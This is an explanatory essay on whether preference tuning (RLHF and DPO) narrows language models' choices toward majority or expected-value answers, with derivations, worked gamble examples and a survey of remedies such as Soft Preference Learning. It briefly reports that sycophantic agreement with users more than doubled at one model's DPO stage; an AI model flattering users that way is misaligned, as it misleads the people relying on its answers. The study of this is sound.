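# Whether preference tuning on idealised rater data moves language models away from the spread of real human choices

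## Preference tuning, human choices and expected value

Preference tuning is one stage in turning a language model into a chat assistant. Developers collect judgements about which of two or more answers is better, then train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. The raters were paid workers in the early systems and are often other models today. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and the simpler direct preference optimisation (DPO).

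One criticism of preference tuning is that training on idealised rater judgements moves a model away from the spread of real human choices and towards whichever option has the highest average payoff. When people are offered either a sure sum or a gamble that pays more on average, they divide, often with most taking the sure sum. But developers select and instruct raters and ask them what a good answer looks like, which may differ from what the raters would choose with their own money. The criticism combines three claims: that raters reward the higher-paying option, that optimisation stops the model from reflecting their disagreement, and that tuned models' choices do move in the predicted direction. Any of these could be true without the others.

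### From base model to assistant

Developers start with a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this by comparing how two models completed the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

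A base model rambles because its probabilities roughly follow how often each kind of continuation appeared in its training text, and nothing in its training marks one continuation as better than another. The people who wrote that text differ widely in their aims and abilities, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

Instruction tuning comes next. The model still learns to predict the next piece of text, but now from requests followed by good answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training method later systems extend. Their raters wrote the example answers themselves.

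Raters then compare answers to the same prompt. In the InstructGPT work, they ranked between 4 and 9 answers at a time. A ranking gives the order of every pair of answers in it, so each one yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

A reward model turns these comparisons into scores. It is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a changed last layer, so that it outputs a single number r for each answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to the judgements:

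P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and adding ten points to both changes nothing because only the gap between them matters. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), a penalty that shrinks as the chosen answer scores further above the rejected one.

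Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. The average penalty is then lowest at a gap of ln(70/30), about 0.85, because the formula returns 70% at that gap. A well-fitted reward model therefore preserves the split between the raters but not the reason for it. The gap would be the same if 70 raters firmly preferred A and 30 firmly preferred B, or if all 100 wavered and would each pick A seven times in ten. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists among the field's tacit premises the idea that one model can represent many users' preferences by pooling them. It adds that economists disagree about whether such pooling is possible at all.

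The final step of the InstructGPT recipe puts the scores to work. The model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm tries to maximise

average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is an answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model at the start of this step, normally the instruction-tuned one. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers that the new model gives. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new model favours answers that the old one seldom gave. Developers add this KL penalty because the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, and its scores become unreliable for text unlike the text it learned from. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, and a small β leaves it freer to chase reward.

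This target has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point for their own method:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Tuning multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. β controls how much disagreement remains. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that, at commonly used values of β, the majority's answer gets a probability far higher than the share of people who prefer it.

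DPO rearranges the same solution to express the reward in terms of the tuned and starting models' probabilities, then puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The language model can then learn directly from pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. The target stays the same, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint still applies through the starting model's probabilities. Switching from RLHF to DPO therefore does not obviously avoid any effect the target has on disagreement.

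These steps were more or less the whole post-training recipe in 2022, but are now only part of it. Tülu 3, as Lambert describes it, was trained on about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, and finally through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. In that last stage, a program checks whether an answer is correct, for example to a mathematics problem, without using anyone's preferences.

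The raters have changed too. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the preference data of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's more recent open model. In two sets of 125,000 pairs each, no person compares the answers. In the first set, the "chosen" answer comes from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the "rejected" one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. In the second, a GPT model judges the answers.

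Comparing a base model with a finished assistant shows only the combined effect of all the training in between. Isolating the effect of preference tuning requires copies of the model saved between stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, describes fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning as separate stages, which makes this feasible. For the 7-billion-parameter version, for example, the sycophancy study found that the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled at the DPO stage.

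### A sure $40 or a gamble for $100

A simple choice from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) contains most of what the argument needs. The options are $40 for sure, or a half-chance of $100 and a half-chance of nothing. Suppose that a hundred people face it, and that 70 take the $40 while 30 take the gamble. (These shares are invented for illustration.)

The 70/30 split is the group's choice distribution, the share of choices that goes to each option. The term also applies to one person's varying answers when they face the same choice many times. Researchers can measure a model's choice distribution by sampling its answer repeatedly and counting, or by reading the probability it assigns to each option.

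Expected value is the average payoff of an option, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The gamble has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50, which is more than the $40. Someone who cared only about expected value would always take the gamble, but 70 of the hundred people turn it down.

Under standard decision theory, choosing a sure $40 over a 50% chance of $100 can be rational. The theory averages utility, a measure of how much an outcome is worth to the chooser, rather than dollars. If utility is the square root of the dollar amount, the sure $40 is worth √40, or about 6.3, and the gamble is worth 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5. The $40 therefore has the higher expected utility, although the gamble has the higher expected value. A person with this utility function would prefer any sure sum above $25 to the gamble.

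A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, and sometimes to one with a higher expected value. This preference comes from diminishing marginal utility, which means that a second $50 is worth less to her than the first. People are typically risk-averse about resources, according to Forethought's paper, which proposes training AI systems to have preferences of this kind.

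The 30 gamblers can be just as rational if their utility functions are closer to a straight line. If utility is the dollar amount raised to some power, the square root is a power of 0.5, and anyone whose power is above about 0.76 prefers the gamble to the $40. A population with varied attitudes to risk will therefore split on this choice without anyone making a mistake.

The formal justification for this comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models against their axioms, sets out four conditions on a chooser's preferences between gambles. She can rank any two gambles, ties allowed. Her rankings contain no cycles. A gamble that ranks between two others is exactly as good as some mixture of those two. Mixing both sides of a comparison with the same third gamble never reverses it. This last axiom, independence,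 is the one people most famously violate. A chooser who satisfies all four behaves as if she were maximising the average of some utility function, which can be linear in dollars but need not be.

Some of the literature uses "rational" more narrowly. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), which measures models' attitudes to risk and loss, a rational agent values a 10% chance of $50 exactly as much as a sure $5, and a risk-averse person values it less. By this definition, the 70 people with their $40 are irrational. A finding that a model is "more economically rational than humans" may then mean only that its choices are closer to expected value, without implying that they are better.

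Researchers have long known that people depart from expected value. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 for heads on the first toss and doubles with each further toss. Every possible ending adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4 and so on), so the total is infinite, yet people will pay only a limited sum to play. With the square-root utility above, the game is worth about $5.83. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) uses the game on language models because it elicits an explicit bid, which makes comparison easy. Some well-known patterns in human choice, including the Allais choices, also violate expected utility, so a curved utility function does not account for everything people do.

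### Matching people, following the majority, maximising value

A tuned model facing the $40 choice repeatedly could behave in three pure ways, or in some mix of them. It could match people and take the $40 in 70% of its answers, follow the majority and take the $40 every time, or maximise expected value and take the gamble every time.

The table compares these with a second choice, in which the gamble has a 90% chance of paying $100, so its expected value is $90. Most people would presumably take that gamble. The table's figure of 85 out of 100 is also invented.

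| Behaviour of the model | $40, or a 50% chance of $100 (70 of 100 people take the $40) | $40, or a 90% chance of $100 (15 of 100 people take the $40) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches people | $40 in 70% of answers | $40 in 15% of answers |
| Follows the majority | always the $40 | always the gamble |
| Maximises expected value | always the gamble | always the gamble |

Most people pick the option with the lower expected value in the first choice and the one with the higher expected value in the second. A researcher who saw only the second choice would find that the model always took the higher-value option, without the spread seen in human choices, and might well conclude that tuning had made it an expected-value maximiser. The same data also fit a model that has only learned to give the most popular answer.

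A model can lose the spread of human choices even when there is no expected value to maximise, so the loss is not by itself evidence of expected-value maximisation. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage and 20%, 15% and 10% favour three other policies. The survey question involves no payoffs or probabilities, but a model that puts 99% of its probability on the minimum wage nearly erases the minority views, which is an extreme form of what the literature calls preference collapse.

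A model that always takes the sure $40 may be following the majority, or it may be strongly risk-averse regardless of what most people choose. Distinguishing the two requires more choices with different amounts, including some where most people prefer the gamble but a very cautious chooser would not. Real models will also fall between the pure cases. One that takes the $40 in 90% of its answers has lost some of the human spread and, in doing so, has moved away from expected value.

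### Predicting people, simulating a person and choosing for oneself

Studies that compare models with people give the models different tasks, often all labelled "alignment with human choices". The correct response to the $40 question depends on the task.

In prediction, the model has to forecast what people do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tests this on 10,050 recorded human decisions from bargaining, buying, price negotiation and repeated two-player games. In the $40 choice, a good predictor gives a 70% probability that a person takes the $40, and any preference of its own about gambles should not affect that forecast.

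In simulation, the model answers as a particular person or kind of person, often from a short description. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared simulated lottery choices with those of real participants and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini were both more risk-averse than the people. This is the opposite of what we would expect if tuning moved models towards expected value, although the models were asked to imitate people rather than choose for themselves. A faithful simulator of the hundred people would take the $40 in 70 of its roles and the gamble in the other 30. Its choices would vary between roles but might not vary within any single role.

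A model chooses for itself when the prompt offers it the options directly. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped the preferences of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a tuned model, over gambles with three outcomes. Neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory, a leading description of how people treat risk, fit the pattern even roughly. For this task, the shares of people choosing each option are only a point of comparison, because it is an open question whether a model ought to reproduce them. Rafailov and colleagues give an example that illustrates the difference between predicting human choices and choosing for itself. If half of all people believe a misconception, a model should know that, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers.

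Tuning could therefore change a model's own choices without affecting its knowledge of people, or make its predictions worse without changing its risk preferences. A result on one task is weak evidence about another, and some studies combine the tasks. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) has models classify the risk preference of 400 personas, which is a kind of prediction, and then decide between stocks and bonds for each persona, which is simulation. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, generated the personas, so both tests compare models with model-generated descriptions of people. The study also switched off random sampling, so each prompt always produces the same answer. This is sensible for reproducibility, but any spread in the results has to come from differences between personas.

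Lambert, Gilbert and Zick draw a matching distinction for humans, taken from the economist Amartya Sen, between choice ("what do I want?") and preference ("is X better than Y?"). The 70 people who take the $40 have made a choice. A rater comparing two pieces of financial advice expresses a preference about answers, and she may well rate the one that recommends the gamble higher even if she would take the $40 herself.

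### Why correlation cannot detect a lost spread

Suppose researchers have offered the same five choices to people and to two models, and have recorded how often each took the sure sum. One natural summary is the correlation between a model's shares and the human ones. Correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together, and it rescales both series before comparing them. The size of the swings drops out of the calculation. With invented numbers:

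| Share taking the sure sum | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 | Choice 4 | Choice 5 | Correlation with people | Mean squared error | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | | | |
| Model A | 35% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 65% | 0.95 | 0.002 | 4 points |
| Model B | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 28 points |

Model A's shares are all within five percentage points of the human shares. Model B chooses the majority option, or picks at random with equal probability where people split evenly. Both models' shares correlate equally with the human shares, because Model B's departures from 50% are ten thirds of Model A's. Model B's mean squared error (the average squared difference between its shares and the human shares, written as fractions) is fifty times as large as Model A's.

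The last column gives the total variation distance between the distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all options. With two options, this equals the absolute difference between the shares for either option. In the income survey, which has more than two options, the model that puts 99% on the minimum wage is at a distance of 0.44 from the population, however it divides the remaining 1%, as long as no other policy gets more than its human share.

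Many datasets record single decisions instead of shares, and a common mistake is to score models on these by accuracy, the proportion of decisions predicted correctly. This rewards a model for never predicting the minority choice. In the running example, always predicting the $40 is right 70% of the time. Predicting the $40 at random in 70% of cases, which reproduces the human distribution, is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

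Squared error on the stated probability avoids this. It averages 0.21 for a model that gives 70% and 0.30 for one that gives 100%, and 70% has the lowest average error of any answer. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Slocum and colleagues use the same idea when they describe a well-calibrated model as one whose distribution over outputs matches the population's.

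Correlation still shows whether a model and people find the same gambles attractive. Squared error and distances measure the size of a gap but not its direction. A model that takes the $40 half the time and one that takes it 90% of the time are both 20 points from the human 70%, but the first is more evenly divided than people are and the second is less so. Evidence of a shift towards expected value has to include the direction of the movement, and it has to come from choices like the $40 one, where most people reject the option with the higher expected value.

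## How optimising for approval narrows a spread of preferences

A reward model can record a 70/30 split between raters, and the language model trained on its scores can still give the majority's answer almost every time. The two formulas from the previous section are enough to show why. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores then differ by the log-odds of p:

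r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

In the KL-penalised optimum, the constant Z is the same for both answers, so it drops out of their ratio:

π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The tuned odds are the starting odds times the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues, who prove an equivalent result, put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. With a 70/30 split and β = 0.1, the raters' odds of 7 to 3 become about 4,800 to 1. The table gives the probability of answer A for several splits, assuming the starting model was equally likely to give either answer.

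| Share of raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With no penalty, even the 51/49 split ends with the model choosing the majority option 100% of the time, because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the highest value, however small its lead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this case as its motivating example.

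The reward r and β appear in the formula only as the ratio r/β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Halving every score gives the same optimum as doubling β. The table assumes scores in log-odds units, which Bradley-Terry fitting produces.

Unequal starting odds could cancel the exaggeration, but they would have to be extreme. For the tuned model to finish at 70/30 with β = 0.1, the starting model would have to give the majority's answer only about once in 2,050 attempts. A starting model that matches the raters at 70/30 finishes at 99.99%. Even at β = 1 it finishes at 84%, because the same preference is counted twice, once in the starting model and once in the reward.

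### What the KL penalty does and does not preserve

It may seem odd that a penalty for leaving the starting model does so little to protect its variety. The reason is that the penalty combines two different things:

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + average of log π₀(y)

H(π) is the entropy, the average of −log π(y). It is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and highest for one that spreads its answers evenly. The other term favours answers that the starting model was likely to give. A single coefficient, β, sets the weight of both terms, and Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to this coupling. A developer could raise β to 1 to stop the exaggeration, but that would also strengthen the pull towards the starting model. If the starting model favours answer B by 9 to 1 and 70% of raters prefer A, the tuned model at β = 1 gives A only 21% of the time.

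*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same identity and reaches the same optimum, but concludes that KL regularisation *prevents* mode collapse because it defines collapse differently. Its theorem guarantees that every answer with some probability at the start keeps some probability at the end. In the 80/20 case, the minority's answer keeps a probability of about one in a million, which satisfies the theorem even though the model would almost never give that answer.

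*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another account, in which the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward and the KL term only opposes it. The algebra supports this, since removing the KL term makes the collapse complete. Slocum and colleagues are still right that developers cannot strengthen the KL term without side effects. Current practice has moved towards weakening it. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes a small fixed β as the norm, with no KL term at all in many recipes that train reasoning on verifiable rewards.

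### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues, who introduced the term preference collapse, show that it can happen even when β is not small. At β = 1, the exponent does not distort the raters' shares, but they show that the tuned model still reproduces those shares only if the starting model gave both answers equal probability. If the starting model gave one answer almost no probability relative to the other, that answer remains very unlikely after tuning.

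To see how often this happens, they sampled pairs of answers from two of Meta's models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting models' relative probabilities for the two answers were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences on the same pairs were much more spread out. They suspect that length is responsible, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time), so a longer answer is usually far less probable than a shorter one. If so, the finding is less worrying for opinions than it looks, because a model may be very unlikely to repeat one particular defence of a minority view and still often defend that view in other words.

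Their remedy replaces the KL penalty. They look for a function R of an answer's probability which, added to the reward, makes the optimum equal the shares implied by the reward model, exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all answers. At the optimum, the derivative for each answer has to satisfy

r + R(π) + π·R′(π) + λ = 0

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At the desired solution, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating once more gives

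π·R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

The first two terms are the second derivative of π·R(π), so integrating twice gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The constants do not affect the optimum, and the remaining term, −log π, averages to the entropy. Training should therefore maximise average reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly one on the entropy and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

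In the 70/30 case, if the majority's answer scores 0.85 and the other scores 0, a model that always gives the majority's answer earns 0.85 in reward and nothing for entropy. An even split earns 0.42 + 0.69 = 1.12 (with rounding), and a 70/30 split earns the maximum, 0.59 + 0.61 = 1.20.

The plain version of preference matching failed badly on real text. Perplexity is roughly the effective number of options at each token, and lower values usually mean more fluent text. For OPT-1.3B it was 2,344 with preference matching and about 7 with the standard KL penalty. The gap was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 against 5.48. Xiao and colleagues think the cause may be the number of possible texts. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, and nearly all sequences of them are meaningless, but an entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over those too. A reward model trained on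 sensible answers may not score nonsense low enough to compensate.

A conditional version applies the entropy bonus only to answers whose probability under the starting model meets a threshold, and uses a KL-style term for the rest. Among answers that meet the threshold, its optimum still reproduces the reward model's shares. Xiao and colleagues measured the remaining gap as the KL divergence between the tuned model's preferences over pairs of answers and the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the conditional version lowered this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57. For OPT-1.3B, the reported reduction was from 1.16 to 0.68. Most of the mismatch remains in both cases, and these figures compare the tuned model with the reward model rather than with the raters.

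The threshold that gave the best Llama result also had drawbacks. Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and the average answer more than doubled in length. More surprisingly, the reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method is meant to reward entropy. Values this low look like averages per token, so the longer answers may still have more entropy in total, but the result does not clearly show that the method restored variety.

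### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues keep the pull towards the starting model and give the entropy its own coefficient, α. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

average of r(y) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀)

where H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π₀(y) over the tuned model's answers. For two answers the optimum is

π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)]^(β/α) · (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

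Setting α = β gives standard RLHF and DPO. Setting α = 1 removes the exponent from the raters' odds, and the paper describes the result as proportional representation, weighted by the starting model. This weighting has less effect than in standard training at β = 1, because the starting odds are now raised to the small power β. If the starting model favours the minority's answer by 9 to 1 and β is 0.1, a 70/30 split among raters becomes 65/35. With α = 1, the trained model matches the raters' split exactly only if the starting odds are equal or β = 0. The β = 0 case is the preference-matching objective of Xiao and colleagues.

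In Soft Preference Learning, the ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole answers, flattening their distribution while preserving their ranking. Ordinary temperature scaling flattens each token's probabilities separately, which soon produces nonsense. The next table applies the formula to a 70/30 split with β = 0.1 and equal starting odds.

| α/β | α | Probability of the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
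| 1 (standard DPO) | 0.1 | 99.98% |
| 1.2 | 0.12 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 89% |
| 10 | 1 | 70% |

In their main chat experiment, Slocum and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter assistant, on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, then sampled 16 answers to each of 500 held-out prompts. They plotted each of three diversity measures against each of three quality measures, giving nine trade-off curves. Soft Preference Learning beat DPO with ordinary temperature scaling on all nine, and on six of them it beat every sampling method they tried.

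They sampled 128 attempts at each mathematics problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Their method outperformed standard DPO by 10% on the hardest grade-school problems. Standard DPO did best on the easy and medium problems, where concentrating on the most likely approach helps.

The method performed best between the standard setting and proportional representation, and quality fell at high temperatures. The demonstration of varied stories uses α/β = 2, and 1.2 worked well across the mathematics tests. Under the formula, both settings still turn a 70/30 split into near-unanimity. Most of the practical gain in diversity therefore came from settings far short of proportional representation.

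They also found that DPO made a model's stated probabilities less accurate on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, and that a higher α/β corrected this. Those questions have correct answers, so accuracy here means, for example, that the model is right on 70% of the questions where it reports 70% confidence. A model can meet that standard without matching the views of a divided population.

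### Collapse as the correct solution

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) extend the argument beyond human raters in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. They find that, under common settings, even a model trained perfectly with unlimited computing power would concentrate on one kind of answer. Better optimisation would bring a model closer to this outcome, so the collapse comes from the training objective rather than a failure of the algorithm. With β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10^43 times as likely as a rival that started out equally probable.

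They add that if two answers earn exactly the same reward, their relative odds stay where they started at every value of β. Such ties are normal with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer scores 1. If the starting model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal model. An even split among raters likewise leaves the model with its original odds rather than 50/50.

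They also dispute a popular remedy. Many researchers describe the standard KL penalty, the reverse KL, as "mode-seeking" and recommend the forward KL, with the two models swapped, as "mass-covering". GX-Chen and colleagues trace this intuition to cases where a simple distribution has to fit a complicated one, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to fit both peaks with either penalty. The result depends on the shape of the target, and both penalties can produce a concentrated one. In a compatible result, Xiao and colleagues find that replacing KL with another divergence from the same family does not remove the starting model's influence.

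The question is not settled, since *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes the divergence as a neglected but key factor in preserving diversity under verifiable rewards. Not everyone wants more diversity, however. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the DPO regulariser more mode-seeking to try to improve performance.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards. It picks one good answer as an anchor and raises the reward of each other good answer in proportion to how much less likely the starting model was to give it than the anchor. At the optimum, all answers above a quality threshold are equally likely.

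If raters split 70/30 between two answers and both answers pass the threshold, MARA aims for 50/50 instead of matching the raters. This would suit a search for varied drug molecules, one of the paper's test cases, better than a survey of opinion. A developer who knows the desired shares can aim for them directly. *MaD-RL* (2026) does this by counting how often the model gives each outcome and basing the reward on how those frequencies compare with a known target distribution.

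### How far real training goes

The percentages so far describe the optimum, but real training runs stop before they reach it. Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI seems to use early stopping as one way to limit the bias, but they argue that it cannot remove the bias entirely because the target is still skewed.

The benefit of early stopping depends on how far the run gets. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* finds that, under idealised learning dynamics, the logarithm of the odds between two outcomes changes linearly. Log-odds are therefore a natural scale for progress, and even partial progress on that scale can remove most of the minority's answers. In the 70/30 case at β = 0.1 with equal starting odds, the model passes the raters' 70% after a tenth of the distance. It gives the majority's answer 89% of the time after a quarter of the distance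 and 98.6% after half.

Experiments by GX-Chen and colleagues gave mixed results. In one, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the runs with a standard KL penalty collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The optimum would have preserved the starting odds, so unless those odds were already extreme, the collapsed runs had less variety than the optimum. Stopping short of the optimum therefore doesn't seem to guarantee more variety.

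In their chat experiment the narrowing was slight. They trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model on real user prompts and estimated how many distinct kinds of answer it gave. The starting model averaged 4.01, and two standard reinforcement learning algorithms lowered this to 3.96 and 3.88, well within the margin of error. A measure of diversity in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while variety of wording increased. These changes are far smaller than odds of thousands to one would suggest. The formula gives the direction of the pressure, but its percentages are not forecasts for a finished assistant.

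*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey by two independent researchers, explains that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during training. The derivation also assumes that training recovers the true share p. When a pair of answers has only one label, the observed share is 100% and its log-odds are infinite. The model can then learn about a 70/30 split only by generalising across similar pairs. If it memorises the labels instead, it may become more one-sided than the raters' shares would justify.

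### When the disagreement is noise

Suppose every rater would, on reflection, prefer answer A, but each clicks on the wrong answer 30% of the time. The data look the same as data from a population whose preferences really are split 70/30. With the noisy raters, a model that gives answer A 99.98% of the time has done what everyone wanted. Slocum and colleagues compare the effect to majority voting, which cancels out individual errors, and suggest that noise in the data may explain why quality dropped when they weakened the effect.

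They cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in HH-RLHF and say that much of it is thought to be random. Xiao and colleagues attribute the same 37% to the InstructGPT work instead, and give it as an example of the diversity that models ought to respect. The figure alone cannot show whether the disagreement reflects error or taste. That would take other evidence, such as asking the same raters again to see which answers change, since firm preferences should stay the same between sittings and errors should not.

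Even random variation can be worth keeping. A rater who does not care which of two synonyms an answer uses will choose between them more or less at random, and a model that always uses the one she picked slightly more often will sound repetitive. Slocum and colleagues connect this with the sudden rise in academic writing of certain words that ChatGPT uses especially often.

Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or preference. That restriction seems right, though someone still has to decide which prompts qualify. The $40 question presumably would, because both answers can be rational, but a question about the gamble's expected value would not.

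### Two options, many wordings

The cleanest results concern two answers, but a language model can express one choice in many ways. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If people divide evenly between dogs and cats, a Bradley-Terry model gives all three words the same score. Turning the scores into shares gives each word a third, so cats receive two thirds of the total only because they have two names. The formula assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding an option never changes the relative shares of the others, but people's choices between texts don't follow this rule.

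Preference matching also has this problem. Suppose the model can recommend the sure $40 in three equally good wordings and the gamble in only one, and 70% of raters prefer any of the three to the gamble. Each wording of the $40 gets a weight of 7/3 and the gamble a weight of 1, so a model that matches these preferences perfectly recommends the $40 in 87.5% of its answers. That is more than the 70% of raters who prefer the $40, even though the model reproduces the raters' shares for every pair of texts. Restricting the model to one-word answers avoids this, but most advice is longer.

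### Narrowing towards what raters approve

The reward in these derivations measures approval. "Expected return" in this literature means the average score a model's answers receive in training, and the dollars in a gamble affect that score only if raters take them into account. A training method that maximises expected reward can therefore produce a model that turns down the gamble with the higher expected value in dollars.

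Suppose raters approve of the answer they would choose for themselves in the two choices from the previous section. In the first, 70 out of 100 prefer the sure $40 to a half-chance of $100. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, training on their approval produces a model that recommends the sure $40 in 99.98% of its answers. In the second, 85 out of 100 prefer the 90% chance of $100, and the same training produces a model that practically always recommends the gamble. The model recommends the majority's choice both times, though that choice has the lower expected value in the first case and the higher in the second.

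The outcome changes if the raters judge the advice by another standard. If 55% of them approve of the answer that recommends the 50% chance of $100, perhaps because it does the arithmetic, the optimum is to recommend that gamble 88% of the time, even if 70% of the same raters would have taken the $40 themselves. This is because the exponent amplifies small differences in approval. Tuning would produce an expected-value maximiser this way only if a majority of raters favoured the higher-value answer in choice after choice, including those where most people would take the safer option for themselves.

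The theorem also covers only the answers that raters compared. When a model is asked simply to choose between two lotteries, its training may have included no rated examples of such a choice. Its behaviour then depends on how the training generalises, which the theorem does not cover.

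## Who the raters are and what they are asked

Optimisation can turn a small majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model, so the direction in which tuning moves a model depends on what most raters approve of. The argument that they approve of expected value has four premises:

1. Raters are not a sample of the public.
2. Developers screen raters for agreement with researchers or with one another.
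3. Raters say which answer is better, not what they would do themselves.
4. When the question is about a risky choice, the answer they judge better is the one that maximises expected value.

The argument could hold without the first two. Even a random sample of the public would push a model towards expected value if most people recommended gambles that they would turn down themselves. But the argument fails if most raters prefer the answer that recommends the sure $40, however unusual the raters are and however carefully a developer picked them.

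### Who does the rating

Hired raters are not a sample of the public, and a growing industry now recruits specialists for the work. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with contractors, hired more than 30,000 of them in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, and it looks for investment bankers, venture capitalists, astronomers and poets, among others. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that the company claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold (2026) interviewed one of its contractors, Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She tests models with cases from her own practice and grades the answers.

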